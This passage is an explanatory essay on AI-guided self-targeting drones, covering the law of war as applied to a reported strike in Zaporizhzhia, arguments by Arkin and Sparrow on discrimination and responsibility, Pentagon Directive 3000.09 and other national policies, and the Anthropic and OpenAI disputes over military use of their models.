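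An army could also slip known mistakes into the queue and count how many the reviewers notice. Airports test their security staff this way by adding images of fake weapons to luggage X-rays. The trials would need realistic conditions, because an officer who catches 95% of the false targets in a quiet classroom may catch far fewer at the end of a night shift. UNIDIR emphasises the interface between the operator and the weapon, so testers could also vary the display. A screen that shows why the software chose an object may make errors easier to spot.

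Even with measurements, someone has to decide whether it is acceptable for a drone to search for ten minutes without supervision, or for reviewers to miss one error in twenty. But governments could at least argue about the same figures. If Ukraine published how often Hornet operators reject an object that the software has marked, outsiders could better judge how much of a safeguard the operators' approval is.

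## Does the existing law of war cover these weapons, and who answers for their mistakes?

The law of war covers autonomous weapons because it regulates how people attack, whatever weapon they use. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Russia and Ukraine are both parties. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel and Turkey have not joined. Customary law, which applies without a treaty, binds all three to much the same rules on attacks.

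The rules are harder to apply to a self-targeting drone because they assume that attackers know what they are attacking, while the drone's crew knows only the area, the time and the type of object.

### What the rules require before launch

Under the rule of distinction in Article 48 of the protocol, armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective".

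A crew that sends a drone after any tank in an enemy-held sector hasn't picked a specific tank, but nearly every tank there is a lawful target, so it matters little which one the drone finds. It matters more with trucks. In the earlier hypothetical example, more than half of the vehicles the drone marked were civilian. The treaty sets no permitted error rate, but the crew could hardly claim to have directed that attack at military trucks.

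Article 50 of the protocol also requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat him as one, and Article 52 creates a similar presumption for places such as houses and schools. At launch, nobody has seen the particular truck a drone may attack, so nobody can have doubts about it. The software's confidence threshold takes the place of that doubt. If the detector's scores are accurate and the threshold is 60%, the drone will attack some objects that have a 40% chance of being something else. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much doubt is acceptable, and that may be a programmer rather than a commander.

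The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm compared with their "concrete and direct military advantage". The test is what the planner could expect beforehand, not how many people died. A planner who doesn't know which object the drone will hit has to consider every object it might select.

Suppose an area holds ten army trucks. Nine are alone in fields, and one is outside a school, where a strike would kill 20 civilians. If the drone is equally likely to pick any of them, each launch would kill two civilians on average. A commander might accept two deaths to destroy a truck full of ammunition, but probably not 20. The treaty doesn't specify whether to judge the launch by this average. If it allowed that, planners could hide one plainly excessive strike among nine that would harm no civilians. The obvious solution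 is to exclude the school from the search area.

Article 57 sets out the precautions. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

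A crew with no link to its drone can't see when an attack should be cancelled. Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon, so it applies to the crew's decision to use a drone that left them blind, even if one could argue that the duty to cancel lapses when it is impossible to fulfil. If a drone on a fibre-optic cable could have reached the same target with a pilot watching, the planners would struggle to defend using the blind one. If distance or terrain ruled out a cable, they would have to compensate with a smaller area or a safer time, or not attack.

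The duties in Article 57 belong to people, who legally keep them when they hand a task to software. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that rights groups object that autonomous weapons leave robots to interpret international law. This is not the legal position, so the objection is better understood as a warning that people will stop carrying out their duties.

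The fourth rule applies long before any attack. Under Article 36 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, reprinted by the ICRC, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". For an ordinary bomb, reviewers need to know what the warhead does and how accurately the bomb falls. For a self-targeting drone, they also need to know how often it mistakes a bus for an army truck, and in what weather and surroundings. Their findings hold only for the version they tested, since a retrained detector may make different mistakes. The treaty doesn't specify whether a software update makes a weapon "new", and it doesn't require states to publish their reviews.

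### Was the strike in Zaporizhzhia lawful?

The lawfulness of the attack depends mainly on whether the petrol station to which Russian operators reportedly sent the drone was a military objective.

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A petrol station is not military by nature, but it can become a military objective if army trucks regularly refuel there or the army intends to use it as a depot. Zaporizhzhia is close to the front, so some soldiers may well have bought fuel at this station. That alone would not make it a military objective, because destroying it would have brought little definite advantage if they could easily have refuelled down the road.

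Accounts of the strike do not report any military use of the station. Local air defence officials say that Russia has aimed its autonomous drones at petrol station pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. Kramer writes that it is unclear why Russia chose these targets. An attack on a recruitment centre would be much easier to justify than one on a petrol station.

Russian forces have attacked many petrol stations, so the choice of target doesn't seem to come from the software. Ukrnafta (2026), a Ukrainian oil company, says Russian attacks destroyed more than 30 of its stations in the first seven months of the year. Ukrinform's *Russian drone strikes gas station in Kherson region, killing one* (2026) cites prosecutors, who say the strike on 5 June killed one person and wounded five. UNN reported another deadly drone strike on a station in Zaporizhzhia a few days after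 the one on 6 July.

Ukrnafta says its stations supply the population of frontline regions. The company has an interest in saying so, and soldiers may buy fuel there too. But Article 52 requires a judgement about each station at the time of the attack, so a general policy of attacking petrol stations because soldiers use some of them would not comply.

If this station was a military objective, the planners still had to consider the civilians around it. They needed to know how many staff and customers to expect at that hour, how close the apartments were, how far the warhead's fragments would fly and whether the propane tanks might explode. They also needed to know how often this type of drone crashed on its approach, because an unreliable drone endangers people along its route.

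Any commander could foresee that a petrol station would have customers during the day. Irtafax, a Ukrainian news site, reported that the attacks on the city's stations began that morning, while employees and drivers were there, and that one wounded a woman and an 11-year-old boy. Attacking at night would probably have endangered fewer people at the station, although a drone that finds its target with an ordinary camera may not work in the dark.

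Several facts that a court would want are missing:

- whether military vehicles used the station, and what the planners knew about this
- where the software was allowed to look for a target
- how often the drone had failed in earlier tests, and whether the planners had seen the results
- whether anyone had estimated the risk to civilians or considered another time, route or weapon

Russia probably has most of this information. The wreckage could help with the second item.

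The drone's collision with the wall was a machine failure, but whether it affects the legal judgement depends on what people had done beforehand:

| What people did | If the machine worked as planned | If the machine failed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a civilian object | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Attacked a military objective without feasible precautions | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Attacked a military objective with feasible precautions and no reason to expect excessive harm | Lawful, even if civilians died | Probably a lawful accident |

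The Zaporizhzhia strike probably belongs in the first row, since a petrol station is normally civilian and there is no public evidence that this one wasn't. If such evidence emerged, the second row would be more likely than the third. Russia was trying out an experimental weapon in a city. If its planners didn't yet know how well the drone avoided buildings, they should not have flown it past an apartment block.

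In the first row, a perfect detector would have found the propane tanks more reliably, but the attack would still have been unlawful.

### Would machines spare more civilians than soldiers do?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a family car because he might die if he waits. A robot can wait, since the army loses only equipment if the car turns out to be carrying a bomb. It also feels no anger after a soldier is killed. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily.

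Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software placed between the decision to fire and the weapon. It would check each proposed attack against prohibitions from the law of war and the army's own rules, and block any that broke one. He did not claim that existing machines could do this, and in 2013 he supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until researchers had shown that such weapons could.

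Short summaries tend to omit this caution. Semafor reports an unnamed roboticist's view that autonomous weapons "are more discriminate in their killing than scared human soldiers", which is a claim about the present. Kramer reports another version, in which some experts think future weapons should be required to carry AI because a shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit.

The air-defence cases offer some support for Arkin, since people rather than computers probably made the decisive errors aboard the Vincennes and in the loss of Flight 752. But in the Tornado case, the first mistake came from Patriot's computer. The systems in all three cases classify aircraft largely by how they move, so the cases are weak evidence about systems that use a camera to find trucks.

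There is hardly any evidence on whether self-targeting drones attack the wrong targets more or less often than human pilots do. Published hit rates don't show whether the target was the right one. A fair trial would send both over the same mixture of military and civilian vehicles and count the wrong attacks, but no army has published one.

The answer also depends on whom the machine replaces. Arkin's argument is most convincing when the alternative is an infantryman who has to decide at once whether a stranger will kill him. A drone pilot doesn't make himself safer by attacking a truck ten kilometres away that may not be a military target, even though pilots in Ukraine have reason to be afraid because, according to Kramer, they have become prime targets themselves. Replacing a pilot with software therefore brings much less of the benefit Arkin described.

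Software might spare civilians whom an artillery shell would hit, for example by turning a drone away from an ambulance. But it could also send the drone after a bus that a shell would have missed.

Arkin's argument also assumes that the army wants to spare civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) describes the gravest danger as governments deliberately using such weapons against civilians. Some soldiers would refuse an order to do that, but a drone trained to find propane tanks will look for them wherever its owners send it. Its owners also decide whether it carries an ethical governor.

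Even a well-intentioned army would have difficulty applying rules that depend on context. Article 41 protects enemies who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. It applies whether the attacker recognises that someone is surrendering or should have recognised it "in the circumstances".

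In 2023 a Russian soldier named Ruslan Anitin, alone in a trench near Bakhmut, used gestures to plead with the pilots of a Ukrainian drone through its camera. The pilots understood him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, which led him to Ukrainian lines. An object detector trained to find soldiers would have given him the same label before and after he gestured.

Developers could train a detector to recognise raised hands, but wounds are harder to recognise. A man lying still in a field may be wounded, dead, asleep or aiming a rifle. Soldiers would also learn to exploit a drone that spares anyone with raised hands. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to surrender, but it doesn't seem to forbid pretending to surrender just to survive. Developers would then be under pressure to make the drone require stronger evidence of surrender, which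 would put men who really were surrendering at greater risk.

If the Ukrainian "Terminator" drones were searching for people, nobody could have recognised a surrender. That doesn't necessarily make the test unlawful, since artillery crews can't see surrenders either. Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and an army can shell a trench without intending that. But the comparison with artillery weakens the more a drone targets individual soldiers, because a man under shellfire may survive by lying flat, while such a drone gives him no way to escape or surrender.

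Proportionality depends on facts that a camera may not show. Destroying a bridge may be very important on the morning of an offensive and almost pointless once the enemy has retreated, though the bridge looks the same on camera. Arkin's approach partly avoids this problem by not requiring the machine to weigh anything. Programmers could forbid it to attack whenever it detects an unidentified person within 100 metres. That might work in open country, but not when people are sheltering indoors. The enemy could also prevent attacks by parking its trucks near civilians. Article 51 forbids using civilians as shields in this way, but an army that kept losing targets might remove the 100-metre rule from its software.

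Arkin may be right about radars, warships and perhaps tanks in empty countryside, where context seldom changes whether the target is lawful. His claim is still a hypothesis when applied to trucks and people.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow was concerned with what happens after a machine has made a mistake. His *Killer Robots* (2007), which shares its title with Article 36's later paper, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. If a human pilot did this, a court could try him for a war crime. Sparrow argued that in the machine's case nobody could fairly take the pilot's place:

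1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills wrongly, the candidates are its designers, the officer who sent it and the machine.
3. The designers are not responsible if they warned the army about the weapon's limits. The weapon also makes choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
4. The officer is not responsible because his orders didn't determine what the weapon would attack.
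5. The machine is not responsible because nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.
6. So nobody is responsible, and using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow compared these weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but aren't mature enough to bear the blame for what they do.

The fourth premise is doubtful for today's drones. Sparrow's aircraft had its own reasons for killing the prisoners, whereas the Zaporizhzhia drone, if Ukrainian investigators are right, was searching for a kind of object that people had trained it to find. Kramer notes that machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data and that nobody can fully predict what they will do, but this doesn't rule out blame. We blame a man who throws a firework into a crowd even though he can't predict whom it will burn. Likewise, an officer who knows that a detector often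 mistakes buses for army trucks can be blamed for taking that risk, even if he didn't choose the particular bus.

A gap in responsibility remains when the risk was reasonable. If honest engineers tested the drone well, a careful officer sent it to an isolated depot, and it killed a farmer because of a fault nobody could have foreseen, then nobody is guilty. The same is true when a bomb's tail fin breaks and the bomb falls on a village. Few people conclude from such accidents that using bombs is always wrong, so the first premise looks too strict.

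Sparrow could answer that a broken fin doesn't choose whom to hit, whereas an autonomous weapon does. For an object detector, this seems to be only a difference in wording, because mistaking a farmer's pickup for an army truck is much more like a malfunction than like a pilot's decision to murder prisoners. His argument would be stronger if armies used machines that set their own aims.

### Commanders

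Criminal liability covers less than moral blame. Under Article 85, it is a war crime to wilfully attack civilians, or to launch an indiscriminate attack "in the knowledge" that it will cause excessive civilian harm. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly but not negligently.

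An officer who has read that his drone marks more buses than army trucks, and still sends it over a busy road, could therefore be in serious legal trouble. One who never asked for the test results might escape a war-crimes conviction, which gives officers an incentive not to ask. Ignorance becomes a weaker excuse with each attack. Meduza notes that Russia launched its autonomous drones at Zaporizhzhia in waves. Commanders who had learned that one wave killed people in front of an apartment building could not plausibly claim to be surprised by the next such death.

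Article 86 also makes superiors liable if they had information that subordinates were committing breaches and didn't take all feasible steps to stop them. This covers a general who ignores breaches by his drone crews. But a drone is not a subordinate in this sense, so the article doesn't cover a general whose drone makes an error when the crew did nothing wrong.

National law can cover some carelessness that war-crimes law does not. A US Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the Patriot F/A-18 case. In 2023 an Iranian military court gave a prison sentence to the commander of the crew that shot down Flight 752, although many of the victims' relatives dismissed the trial as a sham. In both cases, the state that fired the missile decided whether to punish its own officers.

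### Developers

An engineer who writes careless code does not commit a war crime unless he knowingly contributes to one. But a programmer who works for the army and trains a drone to attack propane tanks at petrol stations has chosen the type of target and arguably belongs to "those who plan" the attack under Article 57.

Lawsuits for damages have not done well either. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives of the dead sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system, partly over alleged design defects. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a US appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether a badly designed display had contributed to the 290 deaths. It held that the government was immune from claims over combat activities, and that the companies' work for it in combat was also protected.

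Other countries' courts may decide differently. But Ukrainian families would find it very hard to sue whoever wrote the Zaporizhzhia drone's software, because nobody has publicly identified the developer, who is probably in Russia.

### States and liability without fault

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under Article 91, a party that violates the protocol must pay compensation "if the case demands", and it is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. If the attack on the petrol station was unlawful, Russia owes compensation no matter who wrote the code or gave the order.

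Getting a state to pay is difficult because the article creates no court and states are generally immune from claims in other countries' courts. The International Court of Justice confirmed this immunity in 2012, after Italian courts had allowed victims of Nazi crimes to sue Germany. In 2023, the Council of Europe set up a Register of Damage for Ukraine, which records claims against Russia, including for the death of close relatives, but doesn't pay them.

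Article 91 also doesn't cover the family of the farmer in the earlier example, because nobody violated the protocol. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, pointed out that an autonomous weapon can cause a serious violation without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so there may be nobody to convict. She compared this to the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured so many people that courts developed modern accident law. She favoured strict liability for these weapons, meaning that the state would pay for the harm without victims having to prove fault. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, she argued that states should pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks too, whatever weapon they use.

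The broader version avoids a serious problem of evidence. If states owed automatic compensation only for autonomous attacks, the Zaporizhzhia families would have to show that software had chosen the target, which even a forensic team with the wreckage couldn't fully establish. Russia could avoid paying by claiming that a pilot was steering. If the rule covered every weapon, the families would only need to show that a Russian weapon had caused the deaths.

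Something similar has happened without a treaty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on the airliner, without admitting legal liability. But the settlement was voluntary, and it took almost eight years and a case before the International Court of Justice.

Paying compensation doesn't punish anyone. A rich state could treat it as a running cost, although a large enough bill might make it test its weapons more carefully. States would also have to agree to the scheme, and those that expect to use many drones have the least reason to agree. Still, strict liability is the best answer to the part of Sparrow's gap that criminal law can't close, because it doesn't require courts to find anyone guilty.

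### Has anyone been investigated or prosecuted?

Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case for violating the laws and customs of war, combined with intentional killing, after the attacks of 6 July, according to Irtafax. Prosecutors open war-crimes cases routinely. *Hostile attacks in the regions of Ukraine*, from the Prosecutor General's Office of Ukraine, reports one opened after a drone attack on a village wounded one woman. The existence of a case therefore doesn't show that prosecutors are examining what the software did. There are no public reports of a suspect, a charge or a trial over the Zaporizhzhia strike, or over any other attack in which a drone reportedly chose its own target.

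The lack of a prosecution over the "Terminator" test is unsurprising, since it is normally lawful to kill enemy soldiers in battle. In Libya, there is no particular attack to investigate. Military investigators examined both Patriot shootdowns in detail, but neither case led to a prosecution.

Articles 85, 86 and 91 apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any other weapon, so Help Net Security goes too far when it argues that no rules govern accountability in their grey areas. Its call for incident reports and forensic investigations is more convincing, since nobody outside Russia can make its army hand over its orders or the drone's settings.

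Article 90 of the protocol created an outside fact-finding commission of 15 members, which can examine serious violations when both states have accepted its authority. Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019, so the commission would need Russia's consent. Even then, it could publish its findings only if all the parties to the conflict asked it to.

The International Criminal Court doesn't need Russia's consent to prosecute crimes committed in Ukraine. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. The charges concern the accused's choice of civilian targets and the harm they could expect. Prosecutors could build a case about attacks on petrol stations in the same way, using orders and the pattern of attacks, without proving what any drone's software selected.

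## What do states and suppliers require of themselves?

The law of war contains no explicit rule that a person must approve each target. Where such a rule exists, a government or supplier has usually imposed it on itself and can change it.

The most detailed public example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise that judgment before launch and leave the software to find the target. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does.

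### How the American directive works

Suppose a company offers the US Army a drone that searches a road and attacks any military truck it finds. The Army would have to take it through five steps:

1. **Classification.** The drone would count as semi-autonomous only if an operator had selected individual trucks or a "specific target group". A general class of targets doesn't count as such a group, and neither does a particular model of tank, so the drone is autonomous.
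2. **First senior review.** Before formal development, two under secretaries (for policy and for research) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the drone. They check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
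3. **Testing.** The Army tests the drone in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and looks for behaviour that nobody anticipated. If the drone can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator.
4. **Second senior review.** Before the Army fields the drone, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research on the panel. The three officials check the test results, the training, the controls and the final legal review. The developers must also have shown that they can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves.
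5. **Later changes.** If new software, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved, the drone goes through both reviews again. After smaller changes, the Army has to check that the critical safety features still work.

None of these steps sets an acceptable error rate. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but it gives no figure and has the under secretary for research oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. A drone that marked one civilian vehicle for every twenty army trucks might pass or fail, depending on the threshold chosen.

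Some weapons are exempt from the two senior reviews but still need testing. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment. Phalanx fits this description. Another exemption covers weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would include some jammers.

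The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the easiest to exploit, because it depends on whether the Pentagon intends the weapon to work autonomously in any of its modes. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but armed forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". A commander would need approval from the senior officials before using such a weapon autonomously, but the only technical step might be changing a setting.

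The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver doesn't cover the testing rules or the law of war.

### Who checks that the Pentagon follows it?

The Pentagon mostly oversees its own compliance with its directive on autonomous weapons. The directive is department policy, not a statute, and department officials review the weapons, oversee the tests and grant the waivers. Congress has added some outside scrutiny through defence acts passed since 2023, which require the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it changes the directive and to report on the autonomous weapons it approves. The public learns much less. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about how it has applied the directive, or to which weapons.

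A report of 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives a rare view of related practice. Its auditors surveyed officials in charge of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a 2021 memo on responsible AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements didn't match the memo's principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor theirs continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

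The survey can't show how often anyone breaks Directive 3000.09, because the sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the directive also requires monitoring after fielding, and it relies on the same principles for weapons that use AI.

The directive applies only to the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't bind the CIA, which has played an active role in American drone strikes abroad. The directive also leaves exports to existing procedures, and Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the United States would lose exclusive control over any weapons it sold.

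### Has Washington replaced the directive?

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, leaving the sentence about human judgement unchanged. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Paul Scharre of CNAS thought the main improvement was practical, because the old text had required a review without explaining how to get one.

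On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision within 90 days, by 3 September. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a review every year. By early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the new version. It may have missed the deadline or issued the revision without publishing it. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, but it may no longer be in force.

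New Pentagon guidance on how US forces pick targets, approved in April but not released, suggests the direction of change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the guidance describes a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor it. The guidance says the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but it also refers to "serious moral and legal dilemmas". It describes a possible future and doesn't exempt any weapon from the directive.

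A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. This may describe current practice with AI, but it goes further than the directive, and no published rule requires the Pentagon to keep to it.

The Pentagon also plans to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo described by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying its own weapons. But the 2023 directive makes the services, Special Operations Command and the defence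 agencies responsible for testing weapons and submitting them for review. Unless the revised directive adds the new command, it will be unclear who has to submit a drone that the command develops.

Congress could put some of the rules into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer drop them by rewriting a directive. A Senate panel has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

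### Ukraine's ban

Ukraine's rule is stricter than the American one but much less clear. Kokhanovskyy, who described the "Terminator" test, said Ukraine hadn't used the technology widely because the defence ministry bans full autonomy in the last stage of an attack. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, others at the same press event said the government requires a person to help identify the target and confirm it. Amy McAuliffe, the weapons technology specialist, called the rule a guideline.

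Small Wars Journal describes it instead as a ban on using AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, that would forbid terminal guidance systems, which Ukraine has bought by the tens of thousands, so the ban must apply to choosing the target rather than steering toward it.

None of these descriptions identifies a statute or an order. The rule is most likely a ministry policy, which the ministry could presumably waive or change. The ministry may already have exempted the tests in Crimea. Nobody has explained who checks that units comply. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st unmanned systems regiment said his unit always keeps an operator in the loop, but he can speak only for his own regiment.

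The rule may not last. Kokhanovskyy said the authorities were talking to defence companies about relaxing it. He runs one of those companies, so he would know about such talks but may also want them to succeed. According to Vision of Humanity, Deputy Defence Minister Yuriy Myronenko has said Ukraine has "partially implemented" full autonomy in some devices. He could have been referring to either navigation or the choice of target.

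### Britain, Russia, Israel and China

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported on 1 June, citing the *Financial Times*, that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were having similar debates.

It is unclear which British rule the officials had in mind. The defence ministry's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. It allows people to exercise control by setting a weapon's limits in advance. If that policy still applies, Britain already allows for weapons that choose which object to attack, and the officials may have wanted to change a stricter practice within the armed forces. Either way, ministers could change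 the policy without a vote in Parliament.

Russia, Israel and China have mainly described their positions in statements to other governments. According to McAuliffe, Russia considers a weapon to be under human control if someone can either set its parameters or deactivate it. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia would meet this standard because people had programmed it, even though nobody could stop it.

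Israel has argued that people apply judgement throughout a weapon's life, including when they design and test it. Harpy meets that standard even though no one ever sees the radar it attacks.

China has proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which its CCW papers describe as weapons that are lethal, act without human control for the whole mission, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn on their own in unexpected ways. If a weapon must have all five features, the ban wouldn't cover a drone that hunts trucks with fixed software.

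| | What people must do | Form | Who can change or waive it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Design for "appropriate" human judgement, test, hold two reviews | Department policy | Pentagon leaders; the deputy secretary can waive the reviews | Pentagon officials, with reports to Congress |
| Ukraine | Confirm the target | Probably ministry policy | Probably the ministry | Unknown |
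| Britain | Be involved in a way that suits the context | Ministry policy | Ministers | The ministry; Parliament can question ministers |
| Russia | Set limits or be able to deactivate the weapon | Statement | The government | No known outside body |
| Israel | Apply judgement over the weapon's life | Statement | The government | No known outside body |
| China | Avoid weapons with a set of extreme features | Statement | The government | No known outside body |

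Additional Protocol I, by contrast, legally requires Ukraine, Britain, Russia and China to review their weapons. They can't waive this duty, though each state conducts its own reviews.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to set a limit that the Pentagon had not set for itself. The US military used Anthropic's language model, Claude, within its Maven targeting software to put intelligence reports into plain language. On 9 January, according to the Arms Control Association, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

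Anthropic didn't object to autonomous weapons on principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. According to Transformer, Anthropic had reportedly entered the Pentagon's competition for voice-controlled drone swarms. Its restriction on autonomous weapons didn't stop Claude from helping officers who approved targets themselves.

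At the end of February, Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and it did so on 4 March. Vision of Humanity reports that the government had never applied this designation to an American company before. President Trump ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that the government should decide how the military uses AI. Elected governments answer for how they fight, and a company that could switch off software during a battle might get soldiers killed. This argument supports a contract that guarantees supply, but it doesn't show that a company must agree to a use for which it considers its product unsafe. The department could have bought another product for that purpose. Instead, it punished a supplier for refusing to allow something the department said it wasn't doing with AI.

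The June presidential memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This includes the companies' work as subcontractors, so they couldn't sell through a partner instead. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

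### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's order against Anthropic. In May it was one of eight companies that signed agreements to put AI on the department's classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Transformer sets out the terms that OpenAI published in the spring:

- The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons.
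- OpenAI supplies its models only through data centres and not for use on board devices such as drones.
- A human must approve high-stakes decisions "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
- OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that check how people use its models.

The third term adds little protection because the policy it refers to is mainly Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a person to approve each target. If the Pentagon loosens the directive, OpenAI's condition loosens too. The first term looks firmer, but it depends on what "autonomous weapons" and "direct" mean in the contract, which OpenAI hasn't published in full.

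Even with the ban on use in devices, a model in a data centre could choose an area, rank the targets and assign drones to them, while a small program on each drone finds the object. Anthropic rejected the distinction between data centres and devices for this reason. A source who knew about the negotiations told The Verge that classifiers couldn't confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the company doesn't "get to make operational decisions".

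### What can a supplier enforce after delivery?

A supplier's control over how its model is used depends on where the software runs. A company that hosts a model can see at least some of how a customer uses it, refuse certain requests and end the service. On a classified network, the company may see very little. Under the June memorandum, agencies must remove the company's power to cut off the service.

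Once a customer has a copy of the software on its own computers, the supplier can only withhold updates or go to court. To win, it would have to prove a breach, and the evidence would be in military records that it probably couldn't obtain. Nvidia is in an even weaker position because it has no contract with the people who put its used modules into Russian drones.

A supplier has the most influence before delivery. A drone maker can leave out any mode that attacks without human approval, and lock the software so that a military unit can't easily add one. If it sells drones with such a mode, customers can use it even if the company asks them not to.

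Neither Anthropic's restriction nor OpenAI's would have prevented any of the attacks described so far. A small image-detection model, such as the free YOLO software that Beskrestnov says Russia uses, is enough to find a truck or a propane tank in a picture. Large language models matter more for planning and recommending targets, and both companies allow military work in those areas.

### Why armies want to drop human approval

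Jamming is the most immediate reason for autonomy. A drone that needs an operator to confirm its target is wasted if jamming cuts the link. This is a good argument for terminal guidance, in which a person picks the target before the link fails, but a weaker one for letting the drone choose. Glavcom cites a Bloomberg report that Ukrainian drones with AI can hit command posts and depots 150 kilometres behind the front. Planners can usually choose such targets before launch, because they don't move. The argument for letting the drone choose is strongest when the targets are vehicles moving beyond the range of any reliable link.

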